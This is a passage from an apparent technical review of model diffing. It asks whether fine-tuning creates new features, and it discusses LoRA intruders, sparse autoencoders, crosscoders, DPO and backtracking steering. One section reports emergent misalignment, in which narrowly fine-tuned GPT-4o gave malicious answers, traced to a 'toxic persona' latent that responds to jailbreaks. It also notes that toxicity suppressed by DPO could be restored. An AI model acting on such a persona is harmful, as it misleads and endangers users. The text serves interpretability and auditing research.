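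Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates. Updates that put all their strength into one random direction created intruders in every layer tested, at the predicted strength. Updates aligned with weaker singular vectors of W produced a large new singular value, but its singular vector was never an intruder. They conclude that "spectral escape and novelty are different events", where "novelty" refers only to angles with the old singular vectors.

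Their law explains the contrast with full fine-tuning, which spread its update over about 385 directions in one model and 345 in another. The update's strongest component was 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. We can therefore infer from the absence of intruders that the update was diffuse, but not whether the model gained features. The number of intruders also doesn't seem to measure what a model has learned. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate of a LoRA run on the model Mistral-7B, the share of layers above the threshold fell from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. If intruders were new features that the task required, we would expect such a large drop to reduce accuracy.

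Two other papers give reasons not to rely on the count. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that carry much of the update's strength, or the reverse. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) finds that the count does not always match the measured quality of the fine-tuned model. To learn whether an intruder corresponds to a feature, a researcher still has to run both models on text and measure projections, and overlap complicates those measurements.

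### OpenAI's persona latents

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study at OpenAI, gives a detailed example of amplification. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team looked for the internal change behind it. They generated datasets of 6,000 examples each, with secure or insecure code, and with correct, subtly incorrect or obviously incorrect advice in eight domains such as health, law and car maintenance. Models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the insecure code or incorrect advice, but not after fine-tuning on the secure code or correct advice.

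They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any token. They trained it on middle-layer activations of the GPT-4o *base* model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then used it to compare the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning.

The search went through several rounds:

- On 44 prompts chosen to bring out misalignment, they averaged each latent's activation over the tokens and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it.
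- They ranked the latents by their mean increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
- They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
- For each of the 40, they looked for the greatest strength that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent, and used the results to select ten latents.

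The latent with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest increase, so they call it #10, and they also call it the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Its peak activation distinguished such prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Steering GPT-4o towards #10 produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

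The ranking used raw differences, which growth in activation length can distort. But the increase in #10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, and the aligned models included some fine-tuned on correct advice in the same domains. General growth from fine-tuning would have affected both groups. The choice of prompts does not explain the result either, since #10 still ranked 58th out of 2.1 million latents when Wang and colleagues used examples from the fine-tuning data instead.

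Wang and colleagues also tested why training would strengthen this latent. They added its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, without changing any weights, and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Strengthening a direction the model already had was therefore enough to reduce the training loss on incorrect advice. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment, even though a single score per answer carries far less information than a worked example, so they suggest that this training may draw on a representation that is already present.

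There is strong evidence that #10 existed before the narrow fine-tuning. The SAE learned the latent from the base model's activations, the latent activates on a recognisable kind of text, and its direction already affected the chat model before that fine-tuning. A leak from a feature with a cosine of 0.02 would rarely put a latent among the 64 most active out of 2.1 million.

This design could not have found a feature that fine-tuning *also* created, because every candidate came from the base model's dictionary. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's width, but in 2,304 dimensions the closest of 2.1 million random directions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with a newly created one. A new feature of strength 10 would then add about 1 to the projection onto the closest latent. If this made the latent more active, the ranking would show that an old latent had been amplified, though that latent is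 only loosely related to the new feature. Most of the new feature would end up in the reconstruction error, which the ranking ignores.

The steering results do not rule out a new direction. Even if a fine-tuned model represented its misalignment along one, steering away from the toxic persona might still suppress the bad answers in later layers. Wang and colleagues also found that no single latent reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. This could be explained by a mixture of amplified latents, either alone or together with something new. A more direct test would replace the misaligned model's middle-layer activations with the base SAE's reconstruction of them. If the misalignment survived, directions from the base dictionary would be enough to carry it at that layer. If it disappeared while the model otherwise worked normally, the part of the activations missing from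 the reconstruction would be the place to look for a new feature.

Wang and colleagues caution that their case was easy. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they expected the model's representations to stay similar enough for a base SAE to work. They suggest that longer training may call for crosscoders. Dumas and colleagues found no interpretable results when they used a base SAE to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their possible explanations include interference from the tokens of the dialogue format, the lack of a causal filter, an SAE that was too small or undertrained, and too large a difference between the models. Either new features in the chat model or a poor SAE could produce this failure.

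## Is a feature new if only its causes or effects have changed?

Fine-tuning can keep a feature's direction but change what activates it (upstream rewiring) or what it causes (downstream rewiring). In the AND example, the retriggered version shows upstream rewiring and the newly read version shows downstream rewiring.

Fine-tuning can change both the causes and the effects of a feature inside a transformer's MLPs. Each MLP neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. It computes an activation m = σ(k·x) from the residual stream x, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and adds m·v to the stream. Fine-tuning changes v's upstream causes by changing k, or by changing earlier layers so that a different x arrives. It changes v's downstream effects when the key k′ of a later neuron comes to overlap with v, because that neuron then responds whenever the model writes v. This also gives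 the later neuron's value vector a new cause, so a change that is downstream for one feature can be upstream for another.

If fine-tuning changes only a feature's effects, the feature is new only by the steering criterion. In the retriggered version, changing v's causes left it old by every criterion, but such a change can make a feature new by its firing pattern if the feature now fires on inputs that no base feature fires on.

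### Preference training and toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, described an apparently clear case of upstream rewiring. They trained GPT-2 medium, an older 24-layer model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely relative to rejected ones, which here were toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

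Lee and colleagues used a linear probe for toxicity to pick out the 128 value vectors in the original model that were most closely aligned with the probe. After DPO, these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions, but they were less active. Small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers had added up to an offset in the residual stream, which moved the stream away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues could also restore the toxic behaviour without retraining, as we would expect if DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them.

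Later work confirmed that the vectors survive, but found that their reduced activity explains only part of the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, set the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four original models to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the drop came from small shifts spread over many neurons, including neurons that write against the toxic direction. Patching all the neurons whose shifts lowered toxicity reproduced more than the full drop in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, 94% of it in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

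A model's features can change even if its value vectors do not. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so a new combination of activations could produce a new direction from the old vectors. But the patch held each patched neuron at a constant value, so the output of those neurons could not vary with the text. Most of the drop in toxicity can therefore be explained without a new feature.

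### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits of attention heads, the units in an attention layer that move information between tokens. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did so 82% of the time.

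Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's accuracy when they disabled all other heads and left the MLPs in place. In the fine-tuned models Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, the same heads reached 73% and 72% accuracy, at least 88% of what the full models achieved. The heads also had the same functions in each model. Some detect the position of the right object, others pass the position on, and the last group fetches the object from there. When the researchers copied the outputs of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism.

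The 88% figure overstates how complete the old circuit is. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit accounts for seven of them in Goat-7B and six in FLoat-7B. A new search in the fine-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original one. The added heads had the same kinds of functions, so the position feature appears to have existed before fine-tuning, but more heads now write and read it.

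Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had mostly chosen tasks on which the base model already did well. They fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks on which the base models did badly. The circuits kept most of their nodes, but their edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes. This is fairly direct evidence of rewiring, although part of the difference comes from the method, which keeps a node in the circuit as long as one of its edges remains. Edges can therefore change a lot while the nodes stay the same.

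Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during supervised fine-tuning. The most important components changed even on tasks the model had already mastered, so poor initial performance is not the only reason that circuits change. Attention changed much more than the MLPs.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (*Beyond Static Interpretability*, August 2026) tried to predict from a model's weights before fine-tuning which components would matter afterwards. On four tasks, only 9 to 12 of the 50 most important components in Mistral-7B were still among the top 50 after full fine-tuning. The forecast correctly identified 14 to 18 of the new top 50. This is only indirect evidence about new features, because the components are weight matrices, and a feature can keep its direction and meaning while different matrices write it. The low overlap may also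 exaggerate the change. By their estimates, ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect, so most of the top 50 have little effect and could easily change rank.

### The backtracking experiment

The best-known evidence for downstream rewiring comes from backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its larger reasoning model R1. They proceeded as follows:

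- The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
- They ran both models on these same reasoning traces and recorded the residual stream at layer 10.
- For each model, they averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. This gave one steering vector per model.
- They added each vector to each model as it generated text, and counted how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared.

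Both vectors were about equally effective at making the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack. The vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and Ward and colleagues concluded that they capture the same representation, which only the reasoning model uses to start backtracking.

They compared the base model's backtracking vector with other ways of disturbing the reasoning model: adding its mean activation, adding random noise, scaling up its existing activations, and steering with vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, although noise alone also made the model write "Wait" more often. They also found that the vector does not simply raise the scores of words like "wait" and "but" in the output layer.

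The evidence is limited to one pair of models. The direction is active almost everywhere in the reasoning traces, including some places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which led Ward and colleagues to suggest that it is one of several signals that the model combines. Counting keywords is also a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering reported. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%.

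The cosine of 0.74 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is far above the 0.016 typical of random directions in these models' 4,096 dimensions, but one model is a fine-tuned version of the other and both processed identical text, so their vectors for almost any property of the text might agree about as well. Measuring the cosine between the two models' deduction vectors would help check this. A cosine of 0.74 also means that 45% of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other. That part of the reasoning model's vector could be new, even though the base model's vector works about as well without it.

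### What the vector might represent

Ward and colleagues computed their vector from traces that the base model did not write. Shortly before a backtrack, a trace may contain a mistake, a hedge or an unproductive calculation. Representing these things would help a model predict the text that follows, and it might also help to represent that a writer in this style is about to change course. The vector could therefore mean something like "this step looks doubtful" rather than represent a plan to backtrack.

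The repurposing claim still holds despite this objection. If the base model represents doubt and the reasoning model backtracks in response to it, then fine-tuning has given an old direction a new effect. Ward and colleagues conjecture that the vector stands for a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. But their suggestion that base models may have latent reasoning capabilities needs more evidence, because recognising doubt in someone else's text is different from being able to act on it.

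To separate these readings, researchers could check whether the direction is active on human-written solutions that contain errors but no backtracking. Activity there would favour doubt over a prediction of what comes next. They could also steer the base model partway through a reasoning trace, where "Wait" is already a plausible continuation. If the model still did not backtrack, an unsuitable context would no longer explain the failure.

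A direct test of where the change lies would join the base model's first ten layers to the reasoning model's remaining layers. If the combined model backtracked at the normal rate without steering, the base model's early layers would already provide what the later layers need, and the change would be in the later layers. If it did not, fine-tuning had probably changed the early layers too, though a mismatch between the two sets of layers could also cause the failure.

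### Knowing how and knowing when

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering could make a base model reason like its fine-tuned version, using nine pairs of models. Four of the fine-tuned models were trained with reinforcement learning, four by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's text, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

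For each pair, they trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over sentences, to sort its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. Finally, they built a hybrid that outputs the next token both models predict when they agree. When they differ, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model continues with that category's vector added.

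On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap for the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, with steering on about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation. That figure apparently includes the model with mixed training, since the four purely distilled pairs average 8.5%. The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base model scored about 69% and both reasoning models about 97%. The hybrid scored 95.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 78.4% for the distilled one.

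Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs suggest that the hybrids' gains depend on the specific vectors used. The full hybrids closed about 77% of the gap, but they closed only 20–28% when the researchers chose the category at random. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrids did worse than the base models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new mechanisms or modifies old ones.

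This does not show that the base models had the corresponding features. Training fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's tokens, so the result shows that the base model's later layers can respond usefully to these directions, but not that the base model ever produces them. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model at every step to decide when to steer. The low figures for distillation are also ambiguous because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their training may have failed to find good vectors.

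Their nine pairs include the one that Ward and colleagues studied. On GSM8K the hybrid scored 44.0%, slightly below the base model's 45.6%, while the reasoning model scored 94.3%. They therefore count the reasoning model among those with new or modified mechanisms, whereas Ward and colleagues describe it as repurposing old representations. The measurements are compatible, because steering the base model failed in both studies. We would expect these failures if distillation had built a new circuit that takes an old direction as its input.

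Hu (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, found a similar result in a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Hu trained a sparse set of extra units to reproduce how fine-tuning had changed the MLPs' computation. About 5,600 of these units, 2.5% of the total, were necessary and sufficient for producing hesitation words such as "wait", though this behaviour also depended largely on computation already in the base model. Removing these units made answers shorter, often without lowering accuracy, so a model that produces "wait" more often is not necessarily reasoning better.

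The contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation may really depend on whose text the model learns from. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) used supervised training to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions. Before training, the model started a reasoning block unprompted in 39% of its answers, and afterwards in all of them. Its accuracy when made to reason stayed at about 95%. So supervised training changed when the model reasoned but not how well, the same effect that Venhoff and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning. These results describe behaviour, though, so they do not show which features changed.

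### Role against content

Whether the backtracking direction is a new feature depends on what makes a feature the same in two models. If a feature is defined by its content (the property of the input it tracks), the direction is old as long as it tracks the same property in both models. If a feature is defined by its role (its causes and effects together), the direction is new, because it leads to backtracking only in the reasoning model.

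The argument for defining a feature by its role is that a list of 4,096 numbers can stand for doubt only because of what activates it and what later layers do with it. The definition by Barez and colleagues partly reflects this view, since it requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept. Role is also closer to what auditors care about, because they cannot infer from a base model's representation of doubt that a later version will backtrack.

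Fine-tuning usually alters most weights a little, which slightly changes the effects of nearly every feature. If any such change made a feature new, nearly every feature would count as new. A threshold could exclude small changes, but researchers would have to choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Defining features by their causes and effects also makes rewiring hard to describe, because saying that training gave an old feature a new effect assumes that the feature is still the same one.

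Judging a feature by its content avoids this problem for downstream rewiring, but upstream rewiring can change the content itself. If v once fired on dangerous requests and now fires on all requests, it tracks a different property, even though its direction is the same. The toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium would keep their content if they still fired in the same kinds of context, only less often. We cannot yet apply this test confidently to the backtracking direction, because nobody has established what property it tracks in either model.

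Content still seems the better test of whether a feature is new, provided that researchers report changes in its effects separately. If the backtracking direction does track doubt in both models, it is an old feature in a new circuit. An auditor could steer along that direction in the base model, see no backtracking and wrongly conclude that it would remain harmless after later training.

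## How does a crosscoder decide that a feature belongs to one model?

To judge whether a feature tracks the same property before and after fine-tuning, researchers first have to match the features of the two models. A crosscoder does this during training, because both models share one dictionary. But it does not label any latent as old or new. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training does not force latents to be exclusive to one model, so researchers judge exclusivity afterwards by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors.

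### Two activations in, two reconstructions out

To compare a base model with a chat model, researchers run both on the same text and record the residual stream at the same layer. Each token then gives a pair of activation vectors, h(base) and h(chat). In Gemma 2 2B each has 2,304 numbers, so the crosscoder takes in 4,608. Its encoder computes one activation strength for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU( eⱼ(base)·h(base) + eⱼ(chat)·h(chat) + bⱼ )

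The encoder vectors eⱼ(base) and eⱼ(chat) and the constant bⱼ are learned. The two reconstructions use the same activation strengths but different decoder vectors:

ĥ(base) = Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ(base) + c(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ(chat) + c(chat)

Here c(base) and c(chat) are learned vectors that stay the same for every input. The original loss, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, is

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ·( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ )

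averaged over tokens, where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of the decoder vectors. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged and cut the penalty in half.

The crosscoder is almost an ordinary SAE trained on the 4,608 numbers. The difference is that an ordinary SAE would penalize the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²), while the crosscoder penalizes the sum of their lengths. Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. Removing the base vector reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, but the joint length only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore pushes short decoder vectors toward zero much more strongly.

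Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but they recommend penalizing the sum to find features specific to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an Anthropic follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that penalizing the joint length produces no latents exclusive to one model. Whether a crosscoder finds such latents therefore depends on the penalty as well as the models.

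### The relative decoder norm

Because both models share the activation fⱼ, a latent's contributions to the two reconstructions have the same ratio on every token, namely the ratio of the decoder lengths. The relative decoder norm turns this ratio into a score between 0 and 1. In the version that Minder and colleagues use, it is

½ · ( 1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖) )

As a small example, take two models with two-dimensional activations and a token on which two latents are active:

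| Latent | Activation | Base decoder vector | Chat decoder vector | Adds to base | Adds to chat | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 4 | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4.4, 0) | 0.55 |
| Question about the assistant itself | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

Without the constant vectors, the reconstructions are (4, 0) for the base model and (4.4, 2) for the chat model. Before weighting by λ, the first latent adds 4 × (1 + 1.1) = 8.4 to the penalty, and the second adds 2 × (0 + 1) = 2.

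Minder and colleagues call latents base-only if they score at most 0.1, shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if they score at least 0.9. A shared latent's shorter decoder vector is therefore at least 80% as long as the other, and a chat-only latent's base vector is at most 20% as long as its chat vector. Kassem and colleagues use a simpler formula, one decoder length divided by the sum of both. With the chat length on top, it agrees with the first formula at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. A latent with a base length of 0.2 and a chat length of 1 scores 0.9 on the first formula and 0.83 on the second, so a cut-off of 0.9 is stricter under the second.

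Like the least-squares ratio, neither formula distinguishes a created feature from a strongly amplified one. If a crosscoder reconstructed the AND example exactly, with one latent for AND, that latent would score 0.975 if fine-tuning had amplified the feature and 1 if fine-tuning had created it. It would count as chat-only in both cases.

### Three clusters

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained the first crosscoder for model diffing on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. It had one million latents, whose relative decoder norms formed three obvious clusters: base-specific, shared and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each of the two model-specific clusters had between four and five thousand latents, or about half a percent of the total. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted these latents as signs of features that the model had learned or forgotten in fine-tuning.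 Some of the base-specific latents represented dialogues between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

They picked these examples by hand, and most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret. They described the results as very preliminary and asked readers to treat them like results shown at a lab meeting.

The clusters also appeared in an open model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper for Model-Diffing*, 2024), using 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chatbot conversations. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and together they explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. About 225 latents were specific to the chat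 model and about 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues later reclassified the same crosscoder's latents with their own cut-offs and found 265 chat-only, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fit none of these groups.

Kissane and colleagues examined a chat-specific latent that was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant began to answer, and a base-specific latent that seemed to be active when the assistant started its response. They suggest that fine-tuning may have deleted an outdated representation of dialogue and built a replacement. It might instead have kept one feature and slightly changed when it is active. A high cosine similarity between the chat-specific latent's chat decoder vector and the base-specific latent's base decoder vector would favour the second explanation.

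The choice of text also matters. Kissane and colleagues formatted conversations in a plain "User" and "Assistant" style because Gemma's official dialogue format often breaks the base model. They suspected that some chat features are more active on the official control tokens, which were missing from their crosscoder's data. But if those tokens are included, some of the measured differences may come from how the base model handles symbols it was not trained to use.

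Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation for why so many model-specific latents are hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of a comparable model-specific latent, but it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, a model-specific latent has to be active more often to be included, and it may do so by combining several features.

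In a test on synthetic activations with known features, a crosscoder with 4,096 latents for 450 features learned model-specific latents that were no more active than shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the model-specific latents were more active. Real models probably resemble the second case, so we cannot treat the number of chat-only latents as the number of new features. One latent may represent several new features, or mix new features with old ones.

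### From a zero norm to a new feature

Dumas and colleagues reason that if a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, it doesn't help the crosscoder reconstruct the base model, so its base decoder vector should have zero length. Model diffing relies on the converse, that a base vector of zero length means the base model lacks the concept. The converse does not always hold, because the sparsity penalty can remove a base vector that was useful (Complete Shrinkage), or training can store a shared feature as separate latents for the two models (Latent Decoupling).

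The inference can fail even without these artifacts. Suppose both models write a feature along the same direction u with strength 1. The feature is active on dangerous requests in the base model, and after fine-tuning it is also active on requests for medical advice. One latent cannot represent this exactly, because the ratio of its chat contribution to its base contribution would have to be 1 to 1 on the dangerous requests and 1 to 0 on the medical ones. An accurate crosscoder needs a shared latent for the first group and a chat-only latent for the second, both with u as their chat decoder vector. The chat-only latent's base norm is correctly zero, since the base model writes nothing along u on the medical requests. But the feature is an old one with new triggers, which the previous section called upstream rewiring.

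If the two models use the feature on mostly different inputs, the crosscoder may learn one base-only and one chat-only latent for it. Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their crosscoder with the original penalty and found 109 in which the chat vector of the chat-only latent and the base vector of the base-only latent had a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The pairs involve at most 3.4% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so pairs this similar explain only a small part of the cluster. The search would have missed cases like the medical example, where the old half of the feature is a shared latent.

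The two model-specific clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet are nearly equal in size, which is another hint of splitting. Splitting old features into pairs would produce equal numbers, whereas there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to delete as many features as it creates. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same symmetry in their smaller models, where the interpretable latents on the two sides were active in similar contexts. In their synthetic data, truly exclusive features produced equal clusters only when the true numbers were equal. When they gave both models the same features but made some rarely active at the same time, the crosscoder represented those features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. But the Gemma replication had no such symmetry, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that it depends on the particular models or training set-up.

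A latent's activations do not show which model has the feature. Suppose an encoder gives the two models equal weight, so that a latent's activation is the average of the feature's strengths in them. An activation of 4 could then mean a strength of 4 in both models, or 8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Even a latent classified as chat-only by its relative decoder norm can activate in response to the base model's activations, because that norm does not depend on the encoder.

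The encoder weights may not help either. We can rewrite the encoder's input to a latent, apart from the constant, as

½(e(base) + e(chat))·(h(base) + h(chat)) + ½(e(chat) − e(base))·(h(chat) − h(base))

When the models are almost identical, the second term is small, so training has little effect on the difference between the encoder vectors. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* when they compared a model before and after a form of distillation. The activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, and the difference between the encoders stayed close to its random starting value. They therefore read each version separately by feeding its activations into both inputs.

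Rewiring can also leave no chat-only latent. In the retriggered version of the AND example, the model learns to write 0.05·v on every request, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models exactly with a shared "request" latent and a base-only latent for AND. This solution has a lower loss than keeping v as a shared latent and adding a chat-only one for harmless requests. A researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had removed a feature, when it had made the feature activate on more inputs. A reader of the Gemma replication suggested a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning makes a feature active on every input and the constant vector c(chat) can absorb it, leaving only a base-only latent.

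Minder and colleagues cannot use a crosscoder to distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted, and they name this as a significant limitation of their study.

### Shared latents with different directions

A relative decoder norm near 0.5 shows that a latent's two decoder vectors are about equally long, but they can still point in different directions. Close alignment is by far the most common case, and Lindsey and colleagues took it as a sign that a latent represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. In the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the original penalty, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors.

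Claude 3 Sonnet has a few thousand exceptions, and Kissane and colleagues also found some in Gemma. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later observed that such latents often respond to specific contexts and tend to be active on a single token. In their synthetic data, rotating shared features between the two models lowered the cosines. They take this as support for the idea that these latents are the same features "used differently", but it shows only that rotation can produce low cosines, not that it did so in Claude.

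A crosscoder can store two unrelated features as a single shared latent if they are active on the same tokens. For example, on the line break after a user's question, the base model might have a feature for "new paragraph" and the chat model one for "start answering", along a different direction. Storing both in one latent incurs the same penalty as using two latents with the same activations, and it frees a place in the dictionary. The latent would count as shared even if fine-tuning had created the "start answering" feature.

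Claude 3 Sonnet may have almost as many low-cosine latents as latents specific to the fine-tuned model, so a search for new features that covers only the latter could miss many candidates. To check a low-cosine latent, researchers could look for its chat direction in the base model's activations on other texts. If the base model already represents the same property along that direction, fine-tuning has applied an existing feature to new inputs.

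## Why does a sparsity penalty make shared features look chat-specific?

Minder and colleagues traced both Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling to the crosscoder's original sparsity penalty, which adds up the lengths of the two decoder vectors. This penalty can shrink a weak base vector to zero, and it is no higher when two separate latents represent a shared feature than when one does.

### How a weak base vector disappears

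Suppose one latent represents a feature that both models write along the same direction. Let a be the feature's true strength in one of the models, and let u be the latent's contribution to the reconstruction of that model, which is its activation times the length of the decoder vector. Only this product affects the error and the penalty, so we can fix the activation at 1 and treat u as the decoder length. The part of the loss that depends on u is

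(a − u)² + λu

Its derivative is −2(a − u) + λ, which is zero at u = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, the loss rises with u from the start, so the best length is zero. The fitted strength is therefore

u = max(0, a − λ/2)

Each model has its own error term and its own share of the penalty, so the formula applies to each separately. With λ = 0.5, it subtracts 0.25 from both strengths. A feature with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets fitted strengths of 0.75 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is 1, the same as for a feature that the base model lacks.

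Without the penalty, this feature would score 0.9, just inside the chat-only range. The penalty can distort a weaker feature's score much more, because it subtracts the same amount from every feature. For example, a latent with true strengths of 0.3 and 0.25 should score 0.58 and count as shared. The penalty reduces those strengths to 0.05 and 0, so the latent scores 1 and looks chat-only.

The same effect can occur if fine-tuning makes activations longer overall. Minder and colleagues observed that the chat model's activations are longer than the base model's. Suppose fine-tuning lengthens every activation by 10%, so that a feature of strength 0.24 grows to 0.264. Subtracting 0.25 then leaves 0.014 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. This may be one reason why their crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones (3,176 against 1,437).

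Statisticians know the effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with a similar penalty, and Wright and Sharkey derived it for ordinary SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). They trained an SAE on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the activations. This shrinkage makes an ordinary SAE's reconstruction less accurate, and in a crosscoder it can also change which model appears to have a feature.

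Penalising the joint length of the two decoder vectors would avoid the misclassification, because the best fit then shrinks both strengths by the same factor and preserves their ratio. For strengths of 1.0 and 0.2, the factor is about 0.755, which gives fitted strengths of about 0.755 and 0.151.

### How one feature becomes two latents

Suppose a feature is active on the same tokens in both models, with strength 1 in each. With decoder vectors of length one, a shared latent adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty, before weighting by λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both active on those tokens, together add (0 + 1) + (1 + 0) = 2. The two solutions also reconstruct the activations identically, so they have the same loss.

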